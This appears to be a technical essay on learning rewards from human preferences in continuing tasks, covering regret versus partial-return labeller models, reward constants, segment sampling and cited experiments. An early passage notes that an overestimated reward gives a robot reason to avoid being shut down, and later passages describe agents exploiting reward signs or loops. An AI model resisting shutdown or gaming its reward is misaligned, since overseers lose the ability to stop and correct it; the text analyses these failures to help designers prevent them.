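If the labeller judges segments by total reward, cutting at events can reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons of equal-length segments leave undetermined. When each segment covers one delivery, for example, the constant adds more to the total for a slower delivery.

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change how segments compare under the other two scores, even when their lengths differ. Each segment's reward per minute rises by c, so the differences between segments stay the same. The best long-run rate also rises by c, and if ρ rises to match, R − ρT stays the same for every segment. These scores can therefore help to choose between routes, but not to decide whether the robot is worth running at all.

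This question arises only if the task can end. A robot may be able to switch itself off, an operator may shut it down, or the robot may get stuck in a state it can't leave. Designers usually model these endings as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever. The constant then determines whether running is better than stopping. If the learned reward is too low by 3 per minute, route X seems to earn −1 per minute, so the robot does better by switching off. If the learned reward is too high, a robot that should stop when its work is done has a reason to keep going and to avoid being shut down.

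In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent in a grid receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest path. Adding 2 to every reward changes −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. Under the partial-return model, the two reward functions imply the same preferences between segments of equal length.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, tested a task in which every step gives the same constant reward, +1 in one version and −1 in the other. The agent can alternate between two states until ten steps have passed, or end the episode early. They trained an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on segments of equal length, which all had the same total reward. The labeller's answers therefore contained no information about the reward, and the agent kept the random reward function it started with.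 Some of the 15 runs matched an expert and others did no better than random behaviour. Comparing a five-step segment with a three-step one would have helped, since under the logistic model the labeller prefers the longer segment with probability 0.88 in the first version and 0.12 in the second.

### Fixing the constant with early endings

Knox and colleagues propose a stopgap for tasks that can end. They fix the reward in the absorbing state at 0 and add segments that reach it before their last step. Adding a constant to the reward then changes the rewards before the ending but not those after it, so the constant affects the labeller's choices.

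They tried this on a delivery game in a grid. Most moves cost 1 or 2, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep costs 50. Segments had three steps. From each segment that ended the game on its last step, they made two more by dropping the first one or two steps and adding the same number of steps in the absorbing state. For a typical approach to the destination, the totals are:

- Original: −1 − 1 + 50 = 48.
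- One step dropped: −1 + 50 + 0 = 49.
- Two steps dropped: 50 + 0 + 0 = 50.

Adding c to every reward outside the absorbing state raises these totals by 3c, 2c and c. Knox and colleagues paired each new segment with its original and asked people to compare the two.

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the reward function learned from human answers under the partial-return model led to a score of −12.7 when the early-ending segments were left out. A model based on regret, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones, scored 0.999 on the same data. With the early endings included and all 1,812 answers split into five or ten parts, both models produced near-optimal behaviour from every part. In simulations on 100 random grids, removing the early endings also made the partial-return model perform worse but did not noticeably affect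 the regret model.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement depends on labellers valuing the time after a task ends at 0. People may value that time differently if finishing the task frees the agent to do other useful work. Setting the reward to 0 after the ending also adds information that the labellers' answers don't contain.

Other researchers have dealt with the constant by normalising the learned rewards, limiting their range or penalising large weights in the reward model. These methods also set a constant, but Knox and colleagues point out that the papers don't discuss what the choice implies. For example, shifting the rewards so that their mean over the data is 0 makes an average step as good as being switched off.

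### What the length of an episode gives away

When episodes can end early, an agent may perform well simply because its learned rewards have the right sign. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in methods that learn from expert demonstrations. These methods train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour apart from the agent's, and reward the agent for behaviour that looks like the expert's. One common reward formula is always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while another is always negative, which encourages it to finish quickly.

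Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent can instead go back to state 1 once before finishing, and collect the reward for the first step twice. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path is better only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. A fully trained classifier would set the first step's reward at about 63% of the last step's. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore learn a reward for the absorbing state from the demonstrations, instead of assuming that it is 0.

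*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that in simple environments, the sign of the reward can be enough for an agent to learn a task. Agents with negative rewards learned to complete the task even when the classifier's output was fixed at 0.5, so the rewards contained no information from the expert.

The same problem can distort tests of preference learning. The documentation of imitation, a software library that includes Christiano and colleagues' method, warns that an algorithm can solve MountainCar and CartPole, two standard test tasks, by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". A MountainCar episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and a CartPole episode ends when a pole falls over. By default, the library raises an error if a user trains a preference learner on episodes of varying length. Its documentation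 recommends testing only on episodes of fixed length, and notes that Kostrikov and colleagues' correction only lets every algorithm exploit the same leak. The library does not support tasks that never end.

Cutting a continuing stream at events doesn't cause this leak, because rewards continue after each cut. It would if the training software treated the end of each delivery as a terminal state. The agent would then have a reason to rush or delay the end of a delivery, depending on the sign of its rewards.

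### Labellers who count time differently

Comparing stretches of unequal length identifies the correct constant only if the labeller counts time in the way the model assumes. Suppose the labeller subtracts 2 for each minute a delivery takes, because the robot could be earning that elsewhere, but the designer's model assumes that the labeller judges by total reward. The learned reward is then too low by 2 per minute. Under this learned reward, route X totals 0 and route Y averages −6, so the robot still prefers route X but is indifferent between taking it and switching off. If roadworks close route X, the robot will switch off, even though route Y would actually earn 1 per minute.

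A labeller who judges quality per minute can cause the same error. Suppose two stretches of work both earn a steady 2 per minute, but one lasts 3 minutes and the other 6. This labeller calls them equally good. A model based on total reward fits this judgement only if each minute is worth 0, so the learned reward is again 2 per minute too low.

Other labellers may ignore time. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, they might judge a three-step path and a ten-step path equally good because both reach the goal. The model would then learn a reward of zero for each step, and an agent that does not discount would gain nothing by reaching the goal sooner.

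With fixed windows, the first two habits are harmless. A penalty for time cancels when both segments last equally long, and judging by reward per minute only rescales the scores. If the agent can stop, however, the designer still needs another way to set the constant. The designer could ask the labeller to compare ten minutes of deliveries with ten minutes of being switched off. The durations are equal, so a penalty for time still cancels, and fixing the reward for being off at 0 determines the constant. Knox and colleagues' early-ending segments work similarly, since each has three steps, including those after the ending. The quality of the answers still depends on how well the labeller judges the value of being switched off.

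## Allowing for where segments start and where they leave the agent

The two clips in a pair can be the same length and still begin and end in different situations, and without resets they usually do. A courier clip, for example, may start or stop just before a payment.

Partial return ignores where a clip starts and where it leaves the agent. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but the clip stops before the crash, so the rewards add up to 0. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape, for which it loses some reward. Partial return favours the first clip, but most people would probably favour the second. Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by its regret, which is the value the agent lost by not acting optimally during it.

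### Regret in a task that never ends

In an episodic task with deterministic steps, the regret of a clip is the best total achievable from its first state, minus both the rewards in the clip and the best total achievable from its last state. In a continuing task these totals are infinite without discounting, so the calculation uses the average reward g and the differential value h instead. Here g and h are those of a Blackwell-optimal policy, which also acts well in states it visits only once.

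Optimal behaviour from state s is worth h(s). If the agent takes a step with reward r to state s′ and acts optimally from then on, its behaviour is worth r − g + h(s′). The regret of the step is the difference:

h(s) − [r − g + h(s′)] = g + h(s) − h(s′) − r.

This is never negative, because no first step can improve on optimal behaviour. When the regrets of n consecutive steps are added up, the value of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

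regret = n g + h(first state) − h(last state) − sum of rewards.

Only differences in h matter, so we can set h to 0 at the dock. The courier's best policy is to make rounds, which earns an average of g = 2 per step. Each of the first four steps of a round earns 2 less than the average, so h rises by 2 each time, from 2 at place 1 to 8 at place 4. The last step earns 8 more than the average and brings h back to 0.

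| Three-step clip | h at start | h at end | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three waits | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dock to place 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 2 to dock | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Place 4 to dock, then two waits | 8 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The two models rank the first two clips in opposite orders. Three waits earn more than the first three steps of the round, but those steps bring the robot closer to the payment. The last clip has the highest partial return because it starts one step before a payment, although the robot waits for the other two steps. Each wait has a regret of 1 and each step of the round has a regret of 0, so any courier clip's regret is the number of waits in it.

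The formula also covers clips cut at events. If a delivery starts and ends at the depot, the two values of h cancel and the regret is gT − R. If the reference rate ρ is the best achievable rate, g, this is the score R − ρT with its sign reversed.

With discounting, the regret is V(first state) − [discounted rewards + γⁿV(last state)], where V is the best discounted value. For three waits at γ = 0.99, the regret is 2.85, and it approaches 3 as γ approaches 1.

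When the outcome of an action is random, Knox and colleagues use the expected reward and the expected value of the next state, so luck doesn't affect the regret. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

### What a regret-based labeller reveals

Knox and colleagues prove in three steps that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that with unlimited labels, every reward function that fits them has the same optimal policies as the true one.

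1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. The labels put all clips of a given length in order, so the clips at the top are exactly those with zero regret.
3. The actions in these top clips are the optimal actions in each state, and together they determine the optimal policies.

Any reward function that fits the labels ranks the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof holds for every clip length and doesn't require the labeller to make mistakes. It also applies to average reward, because an agent that takes only zero-regret steps earns a long-run average reward of g.

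Under partial return, an error-free labeller had to see clips as long as the courier's whole round to show whether the payment was large enough. A regret-based labeller can show this by comparing single steps. If the payment is 10, waiting has a regret of 1 and setting out has a regret of 0, so the labeller prefers setting out. If the payment is 4, waiting is the best policy, so g = 1 and place 1 is worth the same as the dock. Setting out then has a regret of 1 and waiting has a regret of 0, so the labeller prefers waiting.

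The gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10 works the same way. The labeller prefers both the winning clip and the losing clip to the safe one if a win is worth 11, but prefers the safe clip to both if a win is worth 9.

The labeller has in effect solved the planning problem, and the answers contain the solution but less information about the rewards themselves. Adding c + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward raises g by c and lowers h by Φ, so the regret stays the same. For example, a reward of 1 for waiting and 2 for every step of the round gives the same regrets as the courier's true rewards. As with comparisons of long-run averages, we therefore can't tell from the answers which step brings the payment.

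### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on human preferences about their delivery game. They first taught people the rewards, expressed as dollars, and let them drive the delivery van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or had not paid attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

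Knox and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check how well each measure predicted the answers. They fitted only the scale of the rewards and measured the loss on held-out answers.

| Model | Average test loss |
|---|---|
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Chance | 0.69 |

A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for chance. Regret was the better model, but it left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. Some of this was unavoidable, because no model can get a loss below 0.69 on an answer of "equally good".

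More direct evidence comes from pairs grouped by their gap in partial return. Within each group, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The regret model also needed fewer answers. When Knox and colleagues split the data into 20 to 100 parts, each with roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model did.

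The game was episodic, so these results are only indirect evidence about continuing tasks. A person judging the van could consider how far it was from the destination. In a task without an end, they would have to judge how much a state brings forward or delays future reward, which may be harder.

People's answers also depend on how the designer asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people's answers towards one preference model or the other. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for these methods.) Showing people each clip's partial return or regret shifted their answers towards the quantity shown. Teaching people to calculate one of the two also worked, with ten people in each group.

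When people learned the calculation in one game and then judged clips from another, training in partial return still affected their judgements, but training in regret did not. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Even so, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of the 60 people in this experiment for poor understanding or inattention, and 19 of 49 in the main training experiment, so the results come from unusually careful labellers.

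### Labellers who don't know the best behaviour

Assmus raises a common objection to regret, that a labeller may not know the optimal policy and so can't estimate how far a clip falls short of it. Knox and colleagues accept that the less expertise labellers have, the less accurate it is to assume they can recognise optimal behaviour. They reply that many methods of learning from demonstrations make a similar assumption, and that they designed the delivery game so that people would find optimal behaviour hard to identify. Regret still predicted the answers better than partial return.

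In Assmus's own model, the labeller only has to extrapolate from the policy in the clip, for example by preferring a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away.

A labeller with mistaken beliefs causes a different problem. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The labeller wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, near the treasure, so prefers clips in which it moves left. A designer who assumes the labeller compares clips by regret, and who knows that the edge is a wall, can explain these preferences only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

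Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the labeller's estimate of the value of the last state. The designer fits the rewards and these estimates separately, so a labeller's false belief about the left edge affects the estimates without distorting the rewards. Their theory suits continuing tasks because it ranks endless futures by average reward and breaks ties by differential value. If the labeller's preferences between clips are consistent with their preferences between endless futures, the fitted reward function ranks those futures correctly.

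A test of the method used two simulated labellers who both wanted a robot to reach a corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the grid wrapped around. They gave different answers about three-step clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the rewards ran from 0 to 1. Larger value estimates slowed learning considerably.

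The theory assumes that the labeller compares clips of every length. Comparing only single steps is not enough, because a single step's score is r + V(last state) and the designer can move any amount from one term to the other.

The bootstrapped return leaves out the value of the first state. This is safe if the designer fits the value estimates, but can be harmful if the designer fits rewards alone. Suppose the courier can also stop at place 4 and idle there for no reward. A labeller who scores single steps by r + h(last state) gives 1 to a wait at the dock, 8 to an idle step at place 4, and 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to the steps of the round. If the designer treats these scores as rewards, idling averages 8 per step and the round averages 6, so the courier idles forever at place 4, one step before the payment. With regret, the values at the start and end of each idle step cancel, and the step scores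 −2.

The opposite mismatch is harmless. A designer who fits both terms also recovers a suitable reward function from a labeller who ignores the future, because partial return is just bootstrapped return with every value estimate set to 0.

### Computing regret during learning

Another objection, a practical one, is that calculating regret requires g and h. Both depend on the optimal policy, which depends on the reward function that the algorithm is still learning. In principle, the algorithm has to solve the whole task again each time it adjusts the rewards.

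Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and prepare a set of policies in advance. For each policy, they calculate how much of each feature it will collect from each state. A policy's value under any candidate weights is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value in the set approximates the optimal value.

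An average-reward version for the courier needs to consider only two policies. Always waiting produces one wait per step, and making rounds produces 0.2 payments per step. If the candidate weights are w for a wait and p for a payment, g is the larger of w and 0.2p.

The method is slower than fitting partial return, and Knox and colleagues found that its loss was unstable during training. It also depends on having suitable policies in the set. But they argue that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, also had to solve a task inside every learning step at first, and that researchers have since extended it to much larger problems.

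### Mistaking advantage for reward

The designer can also avoid the calculation by not recovering the reward. The optimal advantage of a step is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Standard software learns a number for each step such that the sums over clips predict the labeller's answers. These numbers are rewards if the labeller judges by partial return, and optimal advantages if the labeller judges by regret. In the second case, the agent can choose the action with the highest number in each state.

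Most designers use the numbers as rewards either way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the numbers are actually advantages. If the learned advantages are exact, using them as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the planning discount, because no policy can total more than 0 and a policy totals 0 only if it always takes optimal actions.

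Exact advantages can even help, because each one immediately shows whether an action was good. In 100 simulated grids, Q-learning learned faster from exact advantages than from the true rewards. With advantages fitted to 100,000 error-free comparisons, its learning speed was between the two.

Errors in the estimated advantages can cause problems. In an episodic task, if the estimates around a loop add up to more than 0, the agent has a reason to repeat the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent has a reason to end the episode. Knox and colleagues used this rule to predict when treating the estimates as rewards would do better or worse than choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both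 approaches were close to optimal.

A continuing task has no ending to seek or avoid. Dividing the regret formula by n and letting n grow gives

average advantage = average reward − g.

Exact advantages therefore rank every policy, including the poor ones, by its average reward. For the courier, the average advantage is −1 for waiting and 0 for the round, while the average rewards are 1 and 2. An error that adds the same amount to every step doesn't change the ranking either.

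Errors that differ between states can change which loop has the highest average. Suppose the estimates are correct at the dock (−1 for waiting and 0 for setting out) but are −1.5 instead of 0 for each of the four steps from places 1 to 4. The round then averages −1.2, so an agent that treats the estimates as rewards and maximises their average will wait for ever. An agent that picks the highest estimate at the dock will still set out, because the errors are all at places where the robot has no choice to make.

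A low planning discount also reduces the harm in this example. An agent with γ below about 0.74 would set out despite the errors, because it gives less weight to the later steps. With the true rewards, the robot would start to prefer waiting at about the same γ.

The designer could correct the errors by subtracting a constant in each state so that the best action there scores 0. Knox and colleagues found that this removed the difference between the two approaches in 90 small grids. They advise against it in practice because it can ruin the result if the labeller actually judges by partial return. For example, the courier's true rewards at the dock are 1 for waiting and 0 for setting out. Subtracting 1 from both, and 10 from the payment at place 4, makes waiting average 0 and the round average −0.2.

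Choosing the action with the highest number in each state fails in the same way when the numbers are rewards, because waiting has a higher reward than setting out. So a designer who doesn't know how the labeller judges is safer planning with the learned numbers as if they were rewards. This is correct if the labeller judges by partial return, and nearly harmless if the labeller judges by regret and the errors are small. A designer who is confident that the labeller judges by regret can skip the planning.

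Knox and colleagues use the same distinction to reinterpret how developers fine-tune chatbots. Developers typically learn a score for each reply and train the model to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring later turns. If the scores are rewards, this amounts to setting γ to 0 without a good reason, but if they are advantages, the highest-scoring reply is also the best for the whole conversation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea with a fine-tuning method that uses negative regret as its score from the outset.

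### Starting both clips in the same state

If the two clips shown to the labeller start in the same state, the value of that state cancels from the difference in regret, but the values of their last states remain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used such pairs in their experiments on training and on the wording of the question. Partial return and regret can still rank these clips in opposite orders, as they do for three waits and the first three steps of the round, which both start at the dock.

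Comparing only segments that start in the same state also discards information about the reward. Suppose the labeller judges single steps by partial return, and every pair shares a starting state. Adding any function F(s) to the reward of every step that leaves state s changes both scores in a pair equally, so the answers give no information about F. By contrast, logistic comparisons of single steps with different starts determine the reward up to a constant.

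For the courier, the dock is the only state with two possible steps. The answers show only that waiting earns 1 more than setting out. A payment of 10 fits them as well as a payment of 4, but the best policy is to make rounds if the payment is 10 and to wait if it is 4.

Longer clips help once they are long enough to include different amounts of the reward. Every courier clip of four steps or fewer from the dock ends before the payment. Clips that share a length and start at the same place, from 1 to 4, either all include the payment or all miss it. A five-step clip from the dock includes the payment if the courier completes a round, but not if it waits all five steps. Comparing all the five-step clips from the dock determines every reward up to a constant.

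If the labeller judges by regret, comparing single steps with a shared start is enough to find the best action in each state. At the dock, the labeller prefers setting out, and the robot can act on that directly. But the answers still don't determine the function F, so a designer who fits a reward function to them and plans with it may get the wrong policy. The estimates of −1.5 at places 1 to 4 would fit every answer.

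With endless discounted trajectories, only potential shaping remains, as it does when all trajectories begin in the task's starting states. Let D be the difference between two reward functions that fit equally well, and let K(s) be the amount by which D changes the discounted return of every trajectory from s. Any trajectory from s consists of a first step to some state s′ and a trajectory from s′, so

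K(s) = D(s, a, s′) + γK(s′).

Setting Φ = −K and rearranging gives D(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the corresponding result for trajectories that start from one state and the steps those trajectories can reach.

Real clips are finite, so comparing two clips that start in the same state cancels the effect of shaping at the first state but not at the last. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the remaining term, the discounted potential at the last state, vanishes as the clip length tends to infinity. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of that potential still counts after 100 steps.

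Ending both clips in the same state removes the labeller's estimate of the future from the comparison. Marklund and Van Roy found that this made learning faster, especially when the value estimates were large. If the two clips have the same start, end and length, and steps are deterministic, everything in the regret formula except the rewards cancels, so partial return and regret give identical preference probabilities. For example, five waits and one complete round both run from dock to dock. The round has a partial return of 10 and a regret of 0, while the waits have a partial return of 5 and a regret of 5, so the round is ahead by 5 on both measures.

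A designer who is unsure how people judge clips could therefore use such pairs to avoid choosing between the models. These pairs are hard to get because the clips have to be long enough for different behaviour to lead back to the same state, and Assmus notes that in some environments it is impossible even to start two clips in the same state.

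## Drawing pairs from an unbroken stream

In a stream without resets, two segments rarely share both a start and an end, so most systems use whatever behaviour the agent produces. Software picks starting points in the recording, cuts a segment from each and decides which segments to pair.

The agent keeps training while people label the pairs, so they may be judging behaviour it has since abandoned. Christiano and colleagues spread the labels throughout training. For their simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, then gradually slowed the labelling to half the initial rate after 2 million frames and a third of it after 4 million.

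Collecting all the labels at the start produced a reward function that captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The exact schedule seems to matter less. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared constant, falling and rising rates of labelling with the same total number of labels, and found no large gain from varying the rate in most tasks.

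Human labellers don't keep to a schedule. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors worked at uneven rates, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of states. The researchers suggest this as one reason why human labels on Atari games often did only as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller.

### Where segments start

The simplest method is to pick starting points uniformly in time, so the states the agent visits most are sampled most. Suppose that at the dock the courier robot chooses the round 99% of the time. A hundred choices then take 496 steps, only one of which is a wait. Among 1,000 uniformly drawn pairs of single steps, about 4 compare a wait with something else. If the designer samples the six possible transitions equally often, about 278 of the 1,000 pairs do.

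Under the logistic model, both methods estimate the same reward differences, because the probability of an answer depends only on the two clips shown. Uniform sampling gives precise estimates for common behaviour but poor ones for rare behaviour. If the reward function is too simple to fit every answer, it will also fit common behaviour best. A designer who judges policies by how often their clips win needs to sample uniformly or correct for not doing so, because the win rate depends on how often each clip occurs.

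Lee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing pairs on a simulated four-legged robot:

- Uniform sampling draws pairs at random from the recording.
- Coverage sampling picks pairs that are spread out, so that every candidate is close to one of those chosen.
- Uncertainty sampling picks pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hard to predict, or on which several reward models disagree.

Uncertainty sampling worked best, and coverage sampling was no better than uniform sampling. But this was an episodic task, and coverage may matter more in a stream that can drift away from familiar states. The evidence for uncertainty sampling is mixed. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

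*LEMUR* broadens the behaviour before sampling from it. The agent first explores by seeking states far from those it has visited, and software then draws pairs uniformly from this early recording. Choosing the most uncertain pairs instead brought only a modest gain. *UBP2* ranks candidate pairs by the predicted chance that one particular segment wins, plus the disagreement about that chance, so it favours segments that look promising as well as uncertain.

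A designer can choose pairs from recorded behaviour without collecting more. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) score candidate pairs from a fixed dataset by disagreement among reward models or by how much information a comparison is expected to give about the reward. A designer could do the same with months of logs from a continuing task, but could compare only behaviour that the logs contain.

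### Segments that overlap

Two 50-step segments that start one step apart share 49 steps. If the labeller doesn't discount, the shared steps cancel, so in theory the comparison depends only on the two steps they don't share, but a person sees two almost identical clips.

Ten pairs cut from the same few seconds provide less information about the task than ten pairs from different times, because their labels all concern nearly the same rewards. Overlap between pairs can also make a reward function look more accurate than it is. Designers usually hold out some labels to test its predictions, and the test is too easy if the held-out segments overlap those used for training. Holding out whole blocks of time avoids this.

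The dependence is stronger when software derives many comparisons from a few judgements. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who watched an agent learn and continuously rated it on a scale from −1 to 1. Each rating applies to a clip of three consecutive frames. The software takes a window of ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and compares every pair among them. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale's range, it records a tie. It then moves the window forward by one rating and repeats.

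Each window of ten ratings yields 45 comparisons. Ten minutes of watching gives about 1,200 ratings, and so about 53,600 comparisons. Only about 10,800 of these are different pairs, since two neighbouring ratings appear together in up to nine windows. The pairs aren't independent either, because the ten ratings in a window contain only nine independent differences. One bad rating, given when the person looks away for a moment, can affect 90 comparisons. The method makes fuller use of the ratings, but a designer who treated the 53,600 comparisons as independent would be far too confident in the result.

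### Pairs close together and far apart in time

Ji and Chen compare only nearby ratings because people's standards change. Someone may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. Suppose a labeller initially rates the courier's round at 0.8 and a wait at 0.3, but later lowers these ratings to 0.2 and −0.3. The round is rated 0.5 higher than the wait in both periods, but an early wait is rated higher than a late round.

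Ji and Chen found that people often gave very different ratings to similar clips from different times. Changing standards could explain this, but so could random mistakes. Agents also performed noticeably worse when the software compared ratings from any two times, which is better evidence that standards changed.

The agents played bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. After 5 or 10 minutes of human ratings, they trained for 15 or 50 minutes more using the learned reward alone. Learning from comparisons beat fitting the ratings directly in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Combining the reward functions learned from all 50 people, by a vote on each pair, gave the best results in every game.

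This argument for nearby pairs applies mainly to ratings. A labeller who sees two clips side by side judges both by the same standard, even if the agent produced them a month apart. Clips from different times are also more likely to show different behaviour, which makes them easier to compare.

A designer who uses only nearby pairs also has to compare distant behaviours through a chain of intermediate ones, and errors build up along the chain. If the links have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2, the estimated difference across 100 links has a standard error of 2. The courier avoids long chains because it returns to the dock every few steps. Pairs that are far apart help more in tasks whose states change slowly or never recur.

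### A one-way door

In a continuing task, the agent may leave some states for good before a chain of comparisons has linked them to the rest.

Suppose a robot starts in a workshop, where polishing earns 3 per step and sanding earns 1. It can go through a one-way door to a warehouse, where carrying earns 2 and sorting earns 1. The best policy is to stay in the workshop and polish. While exploring, the robot spends ten steps in the workshop, goes through the door and then works in the warehouse for a million steps.

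If the designer draws 1,000 pairs of single steps uniformly from the recording, there is a 98% chance that none of them includes a workshop step. Suppose the designer notices this and adds pairs that compare workshop steps only with each other. The answers show that polishing is worth 2 more than sanding and that carrying is worth 1 more than sorting, but not how the rooms compare. Rewards of 1 for polishing and −1 for sanding would fit the answers just as well, and would make it better to leave the workshop.

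The designer can fix this by comparing polishing with carrying. The robot can't return to the workshop, but people can watch the recording again. With about 80 independent answers, the designer could estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.25. Nearby segments can also link the two activities. Suppose one two-step segment contains a polishing step and the step through the door, and another contains the step through the door and a carrying step. The door step cancels, so comparing the two segments measures polishing against carrying.

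A link is weak if one side always wins. If a workshop clip beat a warehouse clip in all 50 comparisons, the designer could conclude with 95% confidence that the workshop clip's score was at least 2.8 higher, but could not put an upper limit on the gap. It would help to compare both clips with an intermediate behaviour that sometimes loses to the workshop clip and sometimes beats the warehouse clip.

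No choice of pairs helps if the robot never tried sanding before it left. A neural network would still assign sanding a reward, but that reward would be a guess based on similar actions. The designer needs a reset, a simulator or another robot to find out more.

The missing information does not harm the robot in the warehouse, because it will never face a decision in the workshop again, but it matters for a replacement robot that starts in the workshop. The designer should therefore keep the early comparisons. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward function on only the latest 3,000 labels so that it would adapt to new behaviour. Here, the same rule would eventually discard every label about the workshop.

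### What real systems treat as a boundary

Christiano and colleagues used clips of fixed length. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Unlike the agent, labellers could tell when an Atari game had ended because they could see a death on the screen, so their instructions covered how to judge deaths. They were to treat a clip that showed the agent dying as definitely bad and one that began just after a death as average play, and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. Under these rules, labellers judge only what happens inside the clip, which reduces the effect of different starting states.

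When a program supplied the labels, the researchers replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game except Pong. The agent had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons.

Ji and Chen also use fixed clips, but their five-second window limits which clips the software can compare. Their published procedure slides this window along the whole list of ratings, with no exception for the end of a game.

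*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) presents GEAR, a system for training robots with very few resets. In GEAR, reaching a goal marks the boundary between one stretch of behaviour and the next. Once the robot reaches a goal, it tries to return to its starting position, and then the target switches again. The robot therefore practises in both directions without anyone carrying it back.

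Labellers see two states the robot has visited, rather than two segments, and say which state is closer to the goal or that they can't tell. A model learns from these answers to estimate how close a state is to the goal. Every few steps, the robot picks an intermediate target that seems close to the goal and reachable from where it is now.

The reachability check handles the one-way door. The robot may no longer be able to reach many states in the recording, so another model estimates how often it has got from states like its current one to each possible target. The check would rule out the workshop as a target for a robot in the warehouse. In simulations, an earlier method without this check often chose unreachable targets and left the robot trapped. Balsells and colleagues caution that past frequency is a valid guide to reachability only in a small class of systems.

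GEAR also trained two real robots, each starting with about ten human-controlled demonstrations. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room from 453 labels that 40 people provided over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push an object across a table from 200 labels that 22 people provided in an hour. Someone had to nudge the object out of a corner about once every 30 minutes.

Comparing single states removes the need to choose a segment length. The answers also remain useful when the policy changes, because they concern places rather than behaviour. The method suits tasks with a definite goal, but it can't express a preference about how the robot moves, such as driving slowly near people, unless the state includes that information.

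### Pairs the labeller can't tell apart

Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree can select segments that look the same to a person. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan et al., 2024) explains why. Suppose several models' estimates of the difference between two segments' scores typically vary by 0.5 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, the predicted probability that one segment wins varies between about 0.38 and 0.62. If the true difference is 4, it varies only between about 0.97 and 0.99. The models therefore seem to disagree most about nearly equal segments, even though their estimates are equally uncertain in both cases.

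This argument assumes that uncertainty is the same for every pair. In practice, models should also disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, which is the reason for using disagreement.

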